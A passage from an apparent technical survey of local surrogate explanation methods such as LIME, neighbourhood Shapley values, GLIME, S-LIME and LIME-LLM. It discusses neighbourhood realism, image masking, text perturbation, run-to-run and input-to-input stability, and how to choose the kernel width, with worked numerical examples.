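The weights come from the same exponential kernel that LIME uses, with the distance computed only over the features outside S. When σ is very large, all weights are equal and the result is the same as KernelSHAP's.

If income is the only feature, its Shapley value is f(x) minus the average score. The loan applicant scores 0.40, so if the average over everyone in the bank's records is 0.30, income contributes +0.10. In the five-point example, the weighted average over similar incomes was 0.43, which would make the contribution −0.03. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the applicant with everyone in the records and the second with people who earn about the same.

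Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found such a reversal in a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For a very warm day, the ordinary Shapley value of temperature was positive, but the neighbourhood value was negative at small widths. The data are consistent with this, since the correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 across all days but −0.08 among days about as warm as this one. The second correlation is weak, so the reversal may reflect rentals levelling off more than a real decline on hot days.

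Nearby references help keep the queries realistic. Suppose real points lie on a ring of radius 1 and the instance is (0.6, 0.8). Combining it with (−1, 0), on the far side, can give (0.6, 0), well inside the ring. Combining it with its neighbour (0.66, 0.75) can give (0.6, 0.75), which is almost on the ring. On four datasets, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell real cases from combined ones. The classifiers did significantly worse when the references came from a narrow neighbourhood, which suggests the combinations had become more realistic.

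Narrow neighbourhoods cause problems here too. As σ approaches zero, every attribution shrinks to zero because the instance is compared only with copies of itself. Estimates also become noisy where data are sparse. However, trying another width requires no new queries, since only the weights change.

### Scoring explanations at real points

An explainer can also leave the neighbours as they are and test the explanation only on real cases. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe a measure that does this, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Let x be a real case, x′ a point near it, and gₓ the surrogate built for x. The two measures are averages over many real cases and many nearby points:

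ordinary neighbourhood fidelity = average of (gₓ(x′) − f(x′))²

mirrored neighbourhood fidelity = average of (gₓ′(x) − f(x))²

The ordinary measure tests a real applicant's explanation on invented neighbours, while the mirrored measure builds explanations for the invented neighbours and tests them on the real applicant. Lower values are better for both measures. In the pay example, 91% of the ordinary test points would be people who could not exist, and if f behaved erratically there, a surrogate that works for every real person could score badly. The mirrored measure compares the surrogate with f only at real points.

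This protects the test but not necessarily the fitting, because a program that builds each gₓ′ as LIME does still queries f at unrealistic points. Some methods avoid this by fitting the surrogate to a real dataset and weighting its records by their closeness to the instance. Nagarajan and Li show that these methods can overfit when the neighbourhoods are so small that they barely overlap, because each surrogate then depends on only a few records. In their experiments with neural networks, wider neighbourhoods narrowed the gap between the errors on old and new data but raised the error overall. Their mathematical guarantees also become too loose to be useful with many features.

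All these methods leave the fully agnostic setting, though some need more than others:

| Method | What it needs besides queries to f |
|---|---|
| ALIME | enough data to train an autoencoder |
| MeLIME | the training data of f, with examples close to x |
| CALIME | a reference dataset of continuous features, large enough to estimate causes |
| Neighbourhood Shapley values | reference cases, including some similar to x |
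| Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity | real cases on which to test the explanations |

An explainer who has only x could still calculate the mirrored error for that one case by building surrogates at several invented neighbours and checking each at x. This would show whether the surrogates agree with the model at x, but not whether the neighbours are realistic.

### Whether to follow the model or the data

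Researchers disagree about whether unrealistic queries are a fault. Suppose gross and take-home pay always moved together exactly, so that u = v for every real applicant. Models A, B and C would then agree on every real applicant's score, and we could not tell them apart from any sample of real applicants. With LIME's default penalty, the surrogate would give each feature a slope of about ½ for all three models, even though A ignores take-home pay.

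The main argument for following the model everywhere is that an explanation should describe f, and one that credits a feature f never uses is wrong about f. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues mention the same objection to conditional Shapley values, which fill in the missing features from people who share the instance's known values. The method is controversial because it can give a share of the prediction to features unrelated to the model's output.

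Data can also change after training. Suppose a tax cut raises everyone's take-home pay by 0.5 without changing their gross pay. Model A's scores stay the same, B's rise by 0.5 and C's fall by 1. The surrogates fitted to the full circle would have predicted these changes, unlike those fitted to real people.

The argument for staying close to the data is that training does not directly constrain the model's answers elsewhere. Botari and colleagues warn that a surrogate fitted there can be inaccurate where it matters. Someone refused a loan also gains little from learning how their score would change if their take-home pay rose while their gross pay stayed the same, since they cannot make that change.

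The case for following the model is stronger when the aim is to find out which inputs f uses, as in an audit. But that case is stronger for queries about changes that could happen, such as a tax cut, than for queries that mix values at random. Following the data is better for advising an applicant. Neighbourhood Shapley values are a compromise, because they vary features separately but stay close to the data when the width is small enough.

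In the fully agnostic setting, an explainer cannot match the neighbourhood to the data's distribution, because that distribution is unknown. General knowledge can still rule out some unrealistic points, such as applicants whose take-home pay exceeds their gross pay.

### Masked images

For images and text, LIME needs no dataset because it removes parts of the instance, but in an image something has to fill the gap. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed LIME's default procedure for images:

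1. The program divides the image into patches of similar colour, known as superpixels. The photographs in one of their experiments had about 60 each.
2. For each new image, it decides by the toss of a coin whether to keep each patch.
3. It fills every removed patch with that patch's average colour, or with one colour that the user has chosen for all patches.
4. It queries f at 1,000 such images and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the masks.

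The resulting images are not very close to the original. With 60 patches, the coin tosses remove about 30, and nearly every image in the sample is missing between 15 and 45. At the default width, an image missing half its patches has a weight of 0.50, so the surrogate mostly describes how f responds to half-erased pictures. Narrowing the kernel leaves the sample with almost no total weight, a problem that GLIME's sampling method avoids.

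Garreau and Mardaoui proved what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. For a linear model that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a coefficient λ and adds up the results, the answer is simple:

coefficient of a patch = sum over its pixels of λ · (original brightness − replacement brightness)

Suppose a patch has two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.7, and λ is 1 for both. Replacing the patch with black (0) gives it a coefficient of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Replacing it with the average colour (0.8) gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and replacing it with white (1) gives −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4. The same patch supports the prediction, has no influence or counts against it, depending on the replacement colour. Tuning the kernel width would not reveal the problem, because the width makes no difference for a linear model.

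The default replacement causes a similar difficulty for other models. If a patch has nearly the same colour throughout, as a clear sky might, filling it with its average colour barely changes the image. The patch's coefficient will therefore be close to zero even if f relies heavily on it.

The division into patches also affects the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement. If one patch contains the whole shape, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, as a user would expect. If the shape spreads over p patches and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), because the detector outputs 1 only if all p patches remain. When one is present, the chance that the other p − 1 are too is 1/2^(p−1). If the shape spreads over four patches, each therefore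 gets only about 1/8, even if it contains just one pixel of the shape.

For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients, an explanation that averages the model's gradient along a straight path from the original image to the fully replaced one. For a very simple network, the two methods almost always picked the same five most important patches, with an overlap of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. For three large networks, the overlap was between 0.35 and 0.43, still far above the 0.05 expected by chance. Where the resemblance holds, the explanation therefore reflects the model's behaviour along the whole path, which changes with the replacement colour.

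### Deleted words

For text, LIME deletes words without replacing them. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, it first chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and removes every occurrence of each. For a text with ten distinct words, only a tenth of the samples are missing exactly one of them.

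The analysis is reassuring for simple models. If f only checks whether a certain word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If f needs several words together, these get large coefficients and the rest get small ones. The third case is a linear model that uses TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. With a wide kernel, the result is

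coefficient of a word ≈ 1.36 · (the model's own coefficient) · (the word's TF-IDF value)

The program scales the values for each text so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting words therefore raises the values of the words that remain, which makes the factor greater than 1. The factor is about the same for every word, so it does not affect their order.

More complicated models can still give unstable results. For one text, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, with the default at 0.25. Neighbours made by deletion also contain only words from the original, so the surrogate cannot show the effect of adding a word, even if adding "not" would reverse the prediction.

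### Neighbours written by a language model

Deleting words often leaves broken sentences, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary prose can respond to them unpredictably. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to fill the gaps. Both the language model and the classifier can remain black boxes, because the method only sends them text and reads their outputs.

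For each sentence, the program creates 20 masks that mark each word 1 or 0. For each mask, the language model must write a fluent sentence that keeps the words marked 1 exactly as they are and replaces those marked 0. It must also try to preserve the predicted class in half the cases and push the sentence towards a different class in the other half. The program then queries the classifier on the new sentences and fits a linear surrogate to the masks, as LIME does.

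Mihaila and colleagues explained 150 correct predictions by classifiers that judge sentiment, detect hateful or offensive language, or spot ungrammatical sentences. They asked people to mark the words that justified each label, or used existing marks. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one.

| Method | Sentiment | Hateful language | Grammar |
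|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LLiMe, which uses free paraphrases | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients, which need access to the model | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

LIME-LLM beats LIME on every task with every language model. The gap is widest for grammar, where deleting words is particularly unhelpful because it rarely repairs an ungrammatical sentence, so the classifier's output is unlikely to change. The comparison with LLiMe suggests that fluency is not enough. A free paraphrase changes many words at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

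However, these scores measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on the word "Posting" to recognise texts about atheism. A faithful explanation of it would have scored badly on this test, because no person would mark that word. LIME-LLM is designed to mask words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and Mihaila and colleagues refined its instructions on separate examples with marked words. It may therefore score higher partly because the language model can predict which words people find important, regardless of which words the classifier uses.

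The replacement words play the same role as the replacement colour in an image. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will usually change the predicted sentiment, while replacing it with "poor" will not. For sentences meant to change class, the instructions forbid replacing important words with synonyms, so the coefficient of "terrible" partly measures its contrast with an opposite. With only 20 samples, a sentence of more than 20 words has more coefficients than data points, so the result partly depends on the penalty on large coefficients.

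Long documents pose a different problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, give the example of a 6,000-word contract and a language model that answers questions about it. A sample of 1,000 altered contracts is far too small to estimate thousands of coefficients. Their method uses a cheaper language model, the proxy, to decide which words should vary:

1. The program divides the contract into paragraphs and applies LIME to the proxy to find the most important ones.
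2. It divides these into smaller units, such as sentences, and repeats the selection until little enough text remains.
3. It deletes words only from the remaining text, leaves the rest of the contract unchanged, and queries the target model.

To measure faithfulness, Liu and colleagues deleted the words that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. On legal contracts with GPT-4o as the target, the average fall was 0.48 for Focus-LIME, 0 for ordinary LIME, and 0 for explaining the proxy alone with 10,000 samples. With DeepSeek V3 as the target, Focus-LIME scored 0.52 and the other two methods again scored 0.

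This improvement seems to come from varying fewer words, since a version without the proxy, described in the paper's introduction as narrowing the text with the target model itself, scored 0.49 and 0.54. The proxy mainly saves expensive queries. In a further test on film reviews, narrowing the neighbourhood raised the same measure by 11.4% on average. But Liu and colleagues compared the original neighbourhood with the best one they found while narrowing it, which favours the narrower neighbourhood.

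Fixing most of a document can also leave the explanation without a sentence that the target relies on, because sentences the proxy rates as unimportant never vary.

A language model that writes free text does not output a score, so a local explanation needs another way to measure how its output changes. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts SMILE, a variant of LIME, to this case. The program deletes words from a prompt, collects the model's reply to each shortened prompt, and measures how far each reply is from the reply to the full prompt. To do this, it converts the texts into points that represent their meaning and computes the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. A weighted linear fit then estimates how much each word of the prompt affects this distance.

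Dehghani compared several distances by sending about 30 shortened versions of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" to one of OpenAI's models. The linear surrogate explained 71% of the variation with the Wasserstein distance for both prompts and replies, and 32% with the cosine distance for both. Dehghani chose the Wasserstein distance largely because of this result. But changing the distance between replies changes what the surrogate predicts, so the two percentages describe different tasks. One combination of the two distances had a much smaller weighted error, 0.005 against 0.039. The 71% also fell to 34% with 64 shortened prompts, so the good fit with about 30 is weak evidence for the Wasserstein distance.

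A language model that writes or selects the neighbours thus applies a standard of similarity learned from its own training text. When LIME-LLM was tested on the sentiment task, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.58, although the classifier and the sentences stayed the same. Mihaila and colleagues recommend weighting the rewritten sentences by the average of word overlap and similarity of meaning, but word overlap alone did better for grammar and similarity of meaning alone did better for sentiment. An explainer without data can obtain plausible neighbours from a language model, but the explanation then depends on a second black box as well as on f.

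## When the explanation changes from run to run or from input to input

A bank employee who runs LIME twice on the same refusal may get two different explanations, because the program draws new random points each time. The explanation may also change when the applicant's income rises by one euro, or when the employee picks another kernel width. All three kinds of change are commonly called instability, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

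| What varies | What stays the same | A measure |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed, a number that determines which points the program draws | Model, instance and settings | Jaccard index between runs |
| The instance, by a small amount | Model and settings | Local Lipschitz estimate |
| A setting of the neighbourhood, such as its width | Model and instance | Range of each coefficient over the settings |

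### Measuring agreement between runs

The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If one run lists income, debt and age as the most important features and another lists income, debt and savings, they share two of four features, so the index is 0.5.

Researchers also compare runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. It can differ greatly from the Jaccard index. Suppose one run gives three features the coefficients 0.50, 0.05 and 0.04, and the next gives them 0.50, 0.04 and 0.05. The cosine similarity is 0.9996, but the Jaccard index for the top two features is only 0.33 because the runs have just one of those features in common.

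Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices that run from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, which would be 67 for the two lists of three features above. The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of the coefficients:

1. The program calculates a 95% confidence interval for every coefficient in every run.
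2. For each feature, it finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap.
3. It averages these shares over the features.

A high Coefficients Stability Index is weaker evidence of stable coefficients than it appears. If the coefficients' confidence intervals correctly reflect the randomness of the sampling, two intervals for the same coefficient overlap about 99.4% of the time, however wide they are. Coefficients that vary a lot from run to run can therefore still score close to 100.

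A low score means the coefficients vary more than the intervals imply. Narrow kernels can cause this, because the interval formula counts every sampled point, including those with almost no weight. Suppose 50 of 5,000 points share all the weight equally, and the surrogate's errors are about the same size everywhere. The coefficients then vary ten times as much as the intervals imply, and only about 22% of the interval pairs overlap.

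Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit model built from 56,311 Italian loan applications. They ran LIME ten times for one customer whom the model correctly classed as a good payer. With suitable settings, the runs agreed that a credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments mattered most. Each run gave a different explanation when the kernel width and penalty were badly chosen. Running LIME ten times and computing both indices took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could easily do this check routinely.

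### Why LIME's image explanations depend on the seed

*GLIME* traces the problem to the weights. In its experiments, a mask with m missing patches has the weight exp(−m/σ²). For an image with 20 patches and σ = 0.25, this has drastic consequences:

- A typical mask removes ten patches and has a weight near 10⁻⁷⁰.
- A mask that removes a single patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷.
- Only about 2 in 100,000 masks remove at most one patch.

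In a sample of 1,000 masks, the one closest to the original typically removes three patches, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻²¹. With weights this small, LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates, as it does with very narrow kernels for tables, and the coefficients shrink almost to zero. The program still highlights the largest coefficients, but their order depends on the few masks that happen to remove the fewest patches, and a different seed produces different masks.

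These weights depend on both the distance measure and the width. GLIME's experiments use the straight-line distance, whereas the cosine distance would give a typical mask a weight of 0.50 at the same width. Much of the instability therefore comes from using one distance with a width that suits another, as happened when Barrera-Vicent and colleagues switched to the Manhattan distance.

GLIME-Binomial, the version of GLIME that builds these weights into the sampling, keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and then counts all masks equally. With unlimited samples it gives the same explanation as LIME. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds bell-shaped noise instead of removing patches. For one photograph, two seeds and 16,384 samples, the results at σ = 0.25 were:

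| | LIME | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index between the two runs | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| R² of the surrogate | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The perfect score for GLIME-Binomial is puzzling because, at this width, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999. For an image with 20 patches, the chance that any of the 16,384 masks removes a patch is only 4%. A surrogate fitted to identical copies of the original image has no basis for ranking the patches, so two runs could agree simply because the program breaks ties in the same way. Either the experiments used a different scaling or the score is not evidence of a better explanation.

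A larger experiment used 100 photographs with ten seeds each. At σ = 0.25, LIME's index for the 20 most important patches stayed at about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable at narrow widths, while removing the penalty helped only a little. The tiny weights therefore make LIME unstable even without the penalty, because they leave too few masks to determine all the coefficients.

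GLIME also derives how many samples are enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. For d patches, the numbers grow in proportion to these expressions:

LIME: ε⁻² · d⁹ · 2^(8d) · exp(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

GLIME-Binomial: ε⁻² · d⁵ · exp(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

The theorems prove only that these numbers of samples are sufficient. Fewer may be enough, so the theorems don't establish GLIME's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. With 20 patches and σ = 0.25, even the smaller expression exceeds 10³⁴, but GLIME reports stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples.

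### Nearly identical inputs

Two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro would expect similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure whether they get them with the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = the maximum, over points x′ close to x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

E(x) is the list of coefficients in the explanation of x, and the bars denote straight-line length. A large value means that a small change in x can change the explanation a lot. No value is ideal in general, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate to compare methods. The estimate also depends on the units of the features, because distances do.

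In a two-feature example, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The problem also affects methods that use the model's gradient. An invisible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked very different.

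For a method that samples at random, the estimate can mix up instability between runs with instability between inputs. If two runs on the same applicant typically differ by 0.02, comparing the applicant with someone 0.001 away gives a ratio of about 20, even if the model is linear. Using the same random offsets around both points removes most of this effect. The search for the maximum is also incomplete. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 40 evaluations per instance for LIME and SHAP, so the search may have missed worse neighbours.

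In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) connect this kind of stability to the width. They study a simple version of LIME that draws points from a bell curve around x, with standard deviation s, and fits an unweighted linear surrogate. With unlimited samples, the surrogate's coefficients equal the average gradient of f over the bell curve. They prove that the explanation changes by at most G/(2s) per unit of distance, where G is the largest gradient of f, so halving s doubles this limit.

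The model f(z) = |z| shows where the dependence on width comes from. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. The surrogate's slope is the share of sampled points to the right of zero minus the share to the left:

| Width s | Slope at x = −0.2 | Slope at x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.95 | +0.95 |
| 1 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

At x = 0, the surrogate's slope changes at a rate of 0.80/s, above the theorem's bound of 0.5/s. The theorem's constant therefore seems too small for models whose gradient changes sign, but the rate is still inversely proportional to the width.

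The wide neighbourhood gives the more stable explanation here, but it describes neither applicant. Someone at −0.2 lowers their score by moving slightly to the right, while someone at 0.2 raises it, so their explanations should differ. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that explanations tend to be stable near inputs where the model is smooth. A high Lipschitz estimate may therefore result from an erratic model as easily as from a faulty explainer.

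Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. A developer looking for bugs needs to see that the model reacts to background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. The refused applicant's needs are closer to the developer's, because the bank will apply the same erratic model to any new application.

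### Other settings for the same input

The simplest way to measure dependence on settings is to report the smallest and largest coefficient of each feature over a stated range of widths. For the cubic model from the discussion of kernel width, the slope runs from −0.91 to +1 between σ = 0.25 and σ = 2, so even its sign depends on the setting. When only the weights make an explanation local, the explainer can compute the coefficients for every width from a single set of queries, so differences between random samples don't affect the range.

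The range of widths has to be reported with the result, because a wider range can only make the coefficients look less stable. Comparing the results with reruns at a single setting, as in Patel's study of age bands, also shows whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

Settings other than the width need the same check. GLIME compared six ways of filling the removed patches of an image: black, white, red, blue, yellow and each patch's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for the most important patch stayed below 0.7. For one patch the index is either 0 or 1, so the most important patch differed in more than 30% of the comparisons. Sampling noise may account for some of this at narrow widths. But Garreau and Mardaoui's formula shows that each colour leads to different coefficients, however many samples are used.

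### Variance at narrow widths and bias at wide ones

With a fixed number of queries, narrowing the neighbourhood usually lowers the bias but can raise the variance. Bias is the difference between the average explanation and the quantity the user wants to know, and variance is the spread of explanations between runs.

Suppose a model's scores follow the cubic f(z) = z³ − z, but with fine steps like those of a random forest, which scatter the scores by about 0.1 around the curve. The user wants the slope of the curve at x = 0, which is −1. The explainer draws 1,000 points from a bell curve with standard deviation s and fits a straight line. The average slope is 3s² − 1, so the bias is 3s². If the steps are much finer than s, the standard deviation of the slope between runs is roughly

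√[(0.1²/s² + 42s⁴) / 1,000]

| Width s | Bias | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.21 |

At the narrowest width, the points lie so close together that the steps hide the curve's rise and fall. At the widest, a straight line fits the curve badly, so the slope depends on which distant points the program draws. The spread therefore grows at both ends. Without the steps, the narrowest neighbourhood would have the smallest bias and the smallest spread.

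In LIME, a narrower kernel also reduces the effective sample size, because it gives most points almost no weight. GLIME's experiments show how much of LIME's variance comes from this. LIME became more stable as the kernel widened, whereas GLIME-Binomial, which weights all its points equally, became less stable. With 128 samples, GLIME-Binomial's average Jaccard index fell from 0.60 at σ = 0.5 to 0.49 at σ = 5. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts bankruptcies of Polish companies, the explanations needed fewer samples to stabilise in narrow neighbourhoods. The theoretical bound on the number of samples, however, rises for both very narrow and very wide neighbourhoods. They attribute the discrepancy to the worst-case assumptions behind the bound. Their network was smooth, so the result may not carry over to a random forest.

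An explainer who samples close to x and queries a smooth model can therefore use a narrow neighbourhood and still get a stable explanation. If the model's output changes in steps or is only a class, or if the explainer narrows the neighbourhood with LIME's weights instead of sampling closer to x, each reduction in width requires more queries to keep the explanation equally stable.

### More samples

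The obvious cure for differences between seeds is a larger sample, but the user rarely knows how large it must be. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) let the program decide in *S-LIME*, a different method from the *s-LIME* of 2022. It works like this:

1. The program draws a first sample, for example 1,000 points, and adds features to the surrogate one at a time.
2. Before each addition, it takes the two features most strongly correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. It tests whether a new sample would probably rank them in the same order.
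3. If the test fails, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again.

The new sample size is n′ = n · (z* / z)², where z is the test statistic from the current sample and z* is the value the user requires. With a required value of 1.64 and a statistic of 0.5 from 1,000 points, the program would need about 10,800 points. If two features were equally important, the test would never pass, so the user also sets a maximum sample size.

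Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on the same cases. The table gives the average Jaccard index for the single most important feature and for the five most important.

| Case | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient, neural network | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
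| Sepsis, second patient, neural network | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the breast cancer result, LIME's runs all chose the same top two features (the index for the top two was 1.00) and disagreed only about which came first, so the result is less bad than it looks. LIME's runs had little in common on the sepsis model, which has 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time).

LIME used 1,000 points throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. LIME might have been nearly as stable with samples that large. The useful part of S-LIME is its stopping rule, which needs only queries, so it works in the fully agnostic setting.

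### Fixed data instead of random points

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) does not use a random sample. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar cases, finds the cluster containing the training example nearest to x, and fits a linear surrogate to all the cases in that cluster. No step is random, so every run gives the same explanation.

DLIME and LIME were compared on three medical datasets, with each method run ten times for one patient per dataset and model. The Jaccard distance between the explanations, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, was always 0 for DLIME. For LIME it was between 9% and 18% with random forests and between 39% and 58% with neural networks.

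The zero results from the method's design and is not evidence that the explanations are accurate. Zafar and Khan used only two clusters for each dataset, so a "local" explanation could cover a large share of all patients. The method also needs the training data, so it can't be used in the fully agnostic setting.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured stability between runs and between neighbours separately, using cosine similarity for both. For the second, they compared each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. The model was a neural network with four hidden layers. They also tested a method of their own, NDT-LIME, whose surrogate is a decision tree with smooth instead of abrupt splits. Two of their eight datasets show the pattern:

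| Dataset and method | Stability between runs | Stability between neighbours | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, LIME | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.297 |
| California house prices, DLIME | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.260 |
| California house prices, NDT-LIME | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits, LIME | 0.980 | 0.654 | 0.243 |
| Handwritten digits, DLIME | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.285 |
| Handwritten digits, NDT-LIME | 0.816 | 0.563 | 0.577 |

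On all eight datasets, DLIME was perfectly stable between runs but less stable than LIME between neighbours. This may be because two very similar cases can fall into different clusters and so get explanations based on different data. Removing the randomness therefore doesn't make an explanation consistent from one applicant to the next.

The house-price results also show that stability between runs is weak evidence of accuracy. LIME gave nearly the same explanation each time, yet its surrogate accounted for only 30% of the variation in the model's output. The NDT-LIME surrogate accounted for 96% but was slightly less stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute much of the stability of linear surrogates to their inflexibility.

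### Error bars

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, keep the random sample but show the user how uncertain each coefficient is. Their method, BayesLIME, computes a credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains it with, say, 95% probability. In one example from a dataset on criminal reoffending, the intervals overlapped after 100 queries, so it was unclear which features mattered most. After 2,000 queries, the feature for being female was clearly the most important.

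BayesLIME also estimates how many more queries the user needs. For a 95% interval of plus or minus W, after S trial queries, the number is

4e² / [p · (W/1.96)²] − S

Here e² is the average weighted squared error of the surrogate and p is the average weight of the trial points. Suppose 100 trial queries give e² = 0.01 and p = 0.5. An interval of ±0.05 then takes about 23 more queries, and one of ±0.01 takes about 2,970 more.

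The central estimates are the same as LIME's, so the intervals do not change the explanation, but they show the user when the order of its features is still unsettled. With a narrow kernel, however, the intervals can be too small, for the same reason as those behind the Coefficients Stability Index. The average weight p in the formula does not correct for this, because e² contains the same weights and shrinks along with p.

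Slack and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty about the coefficients disappears as the sample grows, while the error due to the surrogate's linear form remains. Very small intervals therefore mean that the program has found the best linear fit for the chosen neighbourhood, but a neighbourhood of a different width can give a coefficient far outside those intervals.

### Agreement across several neighbourhoods

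LINEX, a method by Dhurandhar and colleagues, creates several neighbourhoods of the same instance, called environments, and looks for coefficients that suit all of them. If a feature's effect changes sign close to the instance, the method tends to remove the feature from the explanation. Otherwise, it tends to give a cautious estimate of the effect.

This suits an applicant who wants advice that holds for both small and large changes. But a coefficient of zero can mislead. For f(z) = |z| at x = 0, an environment to the left gives a slope of −1 and one to the right gives +1. A compromise of zero suggests that the feature has no influence, although a move in either direction raises the score. Reporting both slopes would be more informative, though less tidy. An explainer without data must also construct the environments, so it still has to decide how far they should reach.

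### Stable explanations of the wrong thing

A program that answered "income" for every applicant and every model would be perfectly stable by all these measures. Fixing LIME's random seed also makes runs agree, but it doesn't improve the explanation. The user sees one of many possible results and no longer notices that other seeds or neighbourhoods would have given different ones. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing a result, provided the user has first checked several seeds.

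An explanation can be stable for good statistical reasons and still credit the wrong features. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For a person whose feature 6 is slightly negative, small changes to feature 3 have no effect. But if the program varies the features independently and half of the sampled points have a positive feature 6, the surrogate gives feature 3 half the slope it has where feature 6 is positive. Drawing more samples makes this slope more consistent but does not correct it. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME and Shapley values both have trouble identifying the locally important features of such models.

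Visani and colleagues have the same reservation about their own indices, since runs that agree with each other may still be far from the model. Choosing the kernel width for stability alone would tend to favour LIME's widest kernels. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) therefore look for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough near the instance.

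## Rules for deciding how large the neighbourhood should be

In LIME, a wider neighbourhood usually gives a more stable explanation but a poorer fit to the model. Several methods choose the size automatically but require the user to supply something else, such as a target for the fit.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of size as a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its local fidelity and its coverage (the size of the region it describes), where fixing any two limits the third.

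The cubic f(z) = z³ − z shows how. Suppose the explainer draws points evenly between −r and r:

- A straight line with an R² of at least 0.9 can cover a radius of at most 0.85.
- A straight line that covers a radius of 2 has an R² of only 0.64.
- To cover a radius of 2 with an R² of at least 0.9, the surrogate needs more than one straight piece. Three are enough.

Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on a neural network trained on half-moons. They drew 2,000 points evenly from circles of different radii around one instance and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogate also matched the network's classes better. The two smallest circles gave almost the same result. To rule out an unlucky sample, they refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, and the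 change of sign remained.

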